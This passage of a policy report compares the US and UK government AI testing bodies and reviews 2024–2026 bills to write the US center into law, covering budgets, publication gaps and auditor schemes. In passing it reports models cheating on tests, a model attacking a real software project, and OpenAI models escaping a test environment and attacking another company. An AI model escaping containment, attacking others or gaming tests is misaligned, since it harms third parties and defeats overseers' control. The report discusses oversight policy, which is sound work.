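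In July UK AISI published what it called its "first public analysis" of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks in simulated networks. It planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once anyone could download it. The US center was measuring the same gap that month with some of the same tools, including UK AISI's Inspect software, which it used to run its agents.

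The British reports on individual models were therefore also mostly about cyber skills. The difference in scope is clearer in the institute's other work, such as its study of persuasion and its investigation of Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. The US center published nothing comparable on how a model behaves in situations its instructions don't cover, although its research blog discusses models that cheat on tests.

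### Credits in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card covering the model's abilities, its safeguards and who tested it. In the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, Transformer found credits for the UK institute but none for the US center.

This is useful evidence because the developers had no obvious reason to flatter a foreign government at the expense of their own. A flaw in a system card was also found early enough for the developer to act on it. But a company decides what goes into its card, and it would leave out anything a tester had asked it to keep confidential. The US center might have found flaws too sensitive to mention, or spent its time measuring capabilities while the British attacked the safeguards. Two cards are also a small sample, from a period when the center had just changed directors.

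### Ten million dollars or fifteen

The Associated Press and Transformer give different ratios between the UK institute's budget and the US center's, mainly because only Transformer counts the US center's technology loan. The Associated Press's ratio implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year, and Transformer's implies a little under $90 million.

Both comparisons hold if the UK institute's budget is about $85 million, which is 8.5 times the center's $10 million appropriation and 5.7 times the $15 million total with the loan. Exchange rates and different financial years could account for the remaining discrepancy.

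The appropriation is a better guide to the center's long-term finances because the loan runs out. It was also $10 million in 2024, before the center had to study foreign models, data centers and incident response. The $15 million figure better reflects what the center could afford in 2026.

The UK institute has 5.7 times the money and more than three times the staff, so it has at most about 1.9 times as much money per employee. Some of that money goes to outsiders as research grants, so the gap in what each evaluator can spend on tests may be smaller.

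### Why the two records differ

A small budget can explain why the center published less, but it doesn't explain well why the center published what it did. The center had already written the political questions and built a way to score them, so running them on GLM-5.2 would probably have cost little. Testing models on dangerous biology costs more because it needs specialists, and the budget may be part of the reason that work is missing.

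The written remit explains why the center's reports began to cover Chinese models, adoption and political content, since officials asked for all three in 2025. It doesn't explain the lack of reports on American systems, because the clause on assessing adversaries' systems also covers American ones.

The center had access to American models with their filters off and published their scores as comparisons, so access was not the main obstacle either. In September 2026 the British testing body, not the center, reportedly went without Anthropic's latest model.

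Changes of leadership did not stop the technical staff from publishing. The GLM-5.2 report came out three days before Chris Fall resigned as director, and the Kimi K3 report came out three days after. A director with a more secure position might have fought harder to publish results on American models, but those reports had been missing since well before 2026.

Secrecy is therefore the most likely reason for the missing American reports, though the White House did not necessarily order it. The developers may have asked for it when they renegotiated their agreements. Officials may also have found it easier to publish unfavorable findings about Chinese companies, which had no agreements to withdraw from and no allies in the administration.

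Published results are a poor measure of how much testing either body did. The UK institute's July analysis drew on previously undisclosed internal tests from 2025, and the institute never published its biology results for Sonnet alongside the American ones. The US center was reportedly still testing frontier models too, and it could have sent the five developers with agreements anywhere from almost no private reports to dozens since 2024.

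## Writing the US center into law, 2024 to 2026

No law sets out what the US center must do, so officials could legally hold back its reports and replace its chosen director in 2026. Members of Congress from both parties have tried to pass such a law since 2024, but none had passed by early December 2026. Their leading bill would have left decisions about releasing reports and choosing the director to the administration.

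### The 2024 bills and the Senate's second attempt

In April 2024 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to write the AI Safety Institute into law. Under the bill, the institute would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July. In September the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, according to Axios (2024). One of them, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, dropping "safety" from the name nine months before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did.

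That October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year. Developers risked little by supporting one, since neither version required them to hand over a model. But neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Donald Trump had just won an election after promising to repeal the order behind the institute, so Republican leaders probably had little reason to make the institute permanent.

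The same four senators tried again in February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the center 17 functions, including attacking AI systems to find their flaws and listing the occupations that most need training in AI. If a company marked material as confidential, only that company and the center could see it. This restriction might reassure a company that feared a test result would lead to export controls, but it could stop the center from warning the NSA or sharing results with the UK institute.

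### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would do

Obernolte tried again on 18 June 2026, when he introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act with the Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. According to MeriTalk, the bill built on the recommendations of a House task force on AI that Obernolte had co-led. The committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0.

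The bill would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the old acronym, CAISI. It would also put "AI" back in the name, since Trump's "Super Intelligence" order doesn't cover statutes. A clause at the end of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that Obernolte put before the committee, still has "Standards" instead of "Security" in the name.

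Many of the duties match the current remit. The center would test American and foreign models, support voluntary standards and compare progress in the United States with progress in rival countries. Some clauses would strengthen its position in Washington, though:

- It could run classified tests as well as unclassified ones.
- Its director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy between agencies, and could send findings directly to the National Security Council.
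- It would define which AI systems are important enough for national or economic security to count as "covered", in coordination with intelligence and cybersecurity officials.

The June 2026 executive order gave a similar decision to the director of the NSA and left the center out. The bill would not cancel that order, so the government could end up with two official thresholds for powerful models. A seat at the meeting would make it harder for officials to decide what to do about a model without hearing from the people who had tested it, though it wouldn't guarantee the center influence.

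The center would still depend on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, and the bill rules out any power to regulate. The bill would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". Because that wording leaves the decision to the director rather than a White House official, it would have been a useful argument against the reported pause in June. But the commerce secretary appoints the director, who would have no fixed term and could lose the job for insisting on publication.

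Companies would get firmer protection than the public. The center could not disclose a company's information without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. A developer might argue that a test score reveals something about the model it provided, so disclosing the score also requires its consent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the earlier text, at least required the center to publish its standards and guidelines, but the later version dropped that requirement.

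### Why the center did not get $100 million

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the center's appropriation for 2026. Obernolte thought this was too little for the work. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer reported instead that a procedural rule had stopped the amendments before they were formally introduced.

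The committee's record lists the $100 million amendment as offered by Obernolte and withdrawn, as Roll Call reported. Transformer may still be right about the reason. It describes a House rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million in this case. An amendment that broke the rule could have held up the whole bill.

The chairman's remarks fit this explanation. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin suggested the center might need even more money than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the money to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte said nobody could yet know the right amount and that it would be clearer before the full House voted.

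He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on hiring. The bill would let the center pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's salary, well above normal government rates. The 15-person limit is clumsily worded because it covers all appointments under the subsection, which also provides for ordinary staff. A strict reading would therefore cap the entire center at 15 people. Congress probably doesn't intend that, but a hostile secretary could enforce it.

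Even the full $100 million would only have authorized spending. Appropriators can give the center $20 million without the new law, or leave its budget unchanged after the law passes. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations had written to the House appropriators asking for more than the $55 million that Congress had given NIST for AI research and measurement.

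### The larger draft and its auditors

Three weeks before the committee vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It ran to 269 pages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years and place the center in the Commerce Department, without requiring it to be part of NIST.

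The center would also license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These include a model helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.
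2. The developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it enough access to check the plan and how well the company follows it.
3. The auditor reports to the center, which can refer violations to the attorney general.
4. A court can impose fines of up to $1 million a day.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) argued that private auditors would be more agile than a federal regulator. They could probably hire faster and pay better. But developers would choose and pay their own auditors, who might lose business by being strict. The center could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses, though it would need enough of its own experts to recognize a bad audit. According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This immunity would remove one reason to be careful. As Transformer notes, companies would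 have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

The draft lost the most support over preemption, a provision unrelated to the center. For three years, the provision would have overridden state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Democrats objected to losing state protections while Congress was still working out federal ones, and some Republicans objected to the new rules. Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission also opposed the draft.

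The White House was another obstacle because it had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). So supporters of the center had good reason to put it in a separate bill. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that members disagreed much less about testing models than about who should regulate them.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license auditors, rather than the center. That would keep the center's evaluators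 out of regulation, but the under secretary would also need people who understand frontier models, and could easily compete with the center for staff and budget.

### Moving the center out of NIST

The AI Security and Innovation Act permits, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the center elsewhere within the Commerce Department. The secretary can already commission such a study, so the clause adds little beyond a duty to show Congress the result.

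Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center further, to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, according to Transformer. They worry that the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety.

The Energy Department is the strongest candidate to house the center. It runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, has experience with classified work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A center there could test for nuclear and biological risks without borrowing so many specialists. But the department wants AI for its own research, so it would be a customer of the companies it was testing. The center would also lose its daily contact with NIST's standards staff.

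The Pentagon knows the most about military uses of AI. It is also a large buyer of AI, and in 2026 it was in an open dispute with Anthropic, whose models the center has to judge fairly. Its secrecy would make it harder for the center to publish. The State Department could help the center work with foreign institutes, but it has no comparable laboratories, and diplomats might want to delay a finding that embarrassed an ally.

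Making the center a separate agency within the Commerce Department would be less disruptive. Its director could speak to the secretary without going through NIST, and it could keep its existing agreements. But the center would lose NIST's reputation for impartial measurement and have to build its own administration with a very small budget.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A department would have a seat in the cabinet and no older mission that could take priority over testing. But it would take years to build, and a bipartisan majority is unlikely because the sponsors tied it to a ban on superintelligence.

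In a letter of 13 October, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for independent testing capacity at the center and at the Energy Department and its laboratories, supplemented by qualified private testers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they also wanted the center to have enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. Their plan seems the most practical of the proposals because it adds the Energy Department's strengths without breaking up the existing team. The senators addressed the letter to the director of national intelligence and the president's science adviser rather than to Lutnick, whose department runs the center.

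### What a statute did for the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work. It later gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The law also requires the office to publish its annual reports to Congress online. The office therefore has most of what supporters of the US center want from a statute.

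In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, saying they would save money. Its staff fell by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent, according to Defense News. In 2026 the office took its reports off the public internet, including some that had been there for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said this was because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

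That danger may be real, because software can now search thousands of pages for patterns that a human analyst would miss. But it would be a better reason to remove sensitive details than to withdraw whole reports, and the law required publication. Critics also noted that the Pentagon was asking for record spending while releasing less of the information needed to judge it.

The statute kept the office in existence but probably did little else. Similarly, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but left its statute in force. Both cases show that a legal mandate can outlast the means to carry it out, although a department, rather than Congress, weakened this office.

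The law did give Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross grounds to accuse Hegseth of ignoring a legal duty and to demand an explanation by 26 August. When the US center stopped publishing some reports, Senator Ted Budd could only argue that publication was a good idea. But despite the legal duty, the Pentagon had not resumed its reports when the two Democrats wrote.

The comparison has limits. The Pentagon's office tests weapons that its own department is buying, so a bad result embarrasses the defense secretary, while the US center tests products made by private companies. But the commerce secretary promotes those companies, and so has a similar reason to dislike a bad result.

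### Which clauses would bind

The bills differ most in money and location, and much less in how firmly they would protect the center's work.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department | NIST |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum in the section on the center |
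| Access for the center's own tests | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Results | Director may publish evaluations | Center must publish summaries of audit findings | NIST's director may release combined, anonymous data |
| Director | No fixed term | No fixed term | NIST's director is in charge |
| Expiry | Five years | Three years | None in the section on the center |

A duty to publish would give Congress something to enforce, which "may publish" does not. It would help most if it set a deadline and named the person responsible. The law could require the center to send every full evaluation to the relevant committees, publish a version without dangerous details within, say, 60 days, and explain in writing anything it left out. An administration could still break such a rule, as the Pentagon did, but people would notice.

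A fixed term would protect the director less than it seems to, because the law would also have to limit the reasons for dismissal, and the courts have been reducing Congress's power to protect senior officials from a president. A term might still have discouraged the White House from removing Collin Burns, because the White House would have had to give a reason.

Guaranteed access would change the center's work more than any other clause, and no bill in the table provides it. The Great American AI Act draft comes closest, but it guarantees access for the private auditors, not the center. A duty to provide access falls on companies, so a court can enforce it with fines, although an attorney general friendly to the companies might decline to bring a case. The draft partly addresses this by also letting state attorneys general sue over some violations, which would give it some force even under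 an administration that doesn't want to enforce it.

Congress can't set a permanent minimum for funding, because a later Congress can change the law. The 2026 appropriation set only a maximum, "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call. Appropriators could set a minimum by writing "not less than" instead, but it would apply only for the period their law covers.

The Great American AI Act draft would give the center steadier funding through fees. The center could charge auditors and large developers for the cost of its work and spend the money without waiting for another appropriation. The Bureau of Standards gained similar income from calibration fees in 1956. Fees would make the center depend less on appropriators but more on the companies it watches, though a compulsory fee is much safer than one a company can stop paying when it dislikes a result.

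### The risk of writing down a poor scope

A statute can also make a bad mandate harder to change. The AI Security and Innovation Act concentrates on threats such as stolen models, poisoned supply chains, cyberattacks and weapons, and does not list loss of human control as a risk. At the committee meeting, Foushee offered an amendment to add "model misalignment" and "model sabotage", along with risks to children, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). She withdrew it. Less than a month later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

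If Congress had passed the bill that week, a director could still have studied the escape, because the bill allows evaluations of "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and any other action needed for the center's general purposes. The committee also adopted amendments on AI agents, on research into how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. All of these relate to human control, although the bill presents them mostly as technical subjects.

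But permission is weaker than a duty when money is short. A center with $20 million and a long list of security tasks will put those tasks first, and a secretary who dislikes a subject outside the list can call it a distraction. A later Congress might take years to add that subject to the list, while ministers in Britain could give their institute new work on AI incidents with an announcement.

The objection is a good argument for a short list of compulsory subjects that the director can add to but not shorten. It is a weaker argument against any statute, because without one a secretary can remove subjects overnight. The expiry dates would also force Congress to look at the scope again. But a center whose legal basis runs out after three or five years will find it harder to recruit people, and opponents could end it by doing nothing.

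### The bills in December 2026 and the next Congress

Neither these bills nor the American Leadership in AI Act, which also has a section on the center, had become law by early December. All of them will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but the committees will have to start over.

The quickest remaining route was the annual defense bill, which Congress was still working on. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) found that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 had passed as part of this bill. Congress passes it every year, so it can carry small measures into law that could never get their own vote. The fiscal 2026 version had nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Because the center belongs to the Commerce Department,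 adding it to the defense bill would normally require other committees to agree as well.

The center's budget allocation had not risen by early November either, although fiscal 2027, the first year for which the House bills would authorize more money, had begun on 1 October.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. They will then be able to call Lutnick, Cairncross and the center's former directors to hearings, and to subpoena the testing framework, the agreements with developers and any reports that officials held back. They can also ask congressional auditors to examine the center. None of this needs Trump's consent, although the administration can resist a subpoena in court for months. Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate bill, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee as its senior Democrat.

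Democrats can't put the center into law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Democrats could drop the preemption of state rules from a new version of the larger draft, but that might lose the Republicans who accepted new federal rules in return for it. The narrower bill on the center has a better chance, since every Republican who voted on it in committee supported it.

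Spending bills need Trump's signature too, but he needs them as much as Congress does, because much of the government shuts down without them. Democrats could therefore bargain for minimum funding for the center and a rider barring officials from using federal money to block its reports. Much as the 1996 rider discouraged gun research, this one could protect AI research for as long as Congress kept renewing it.
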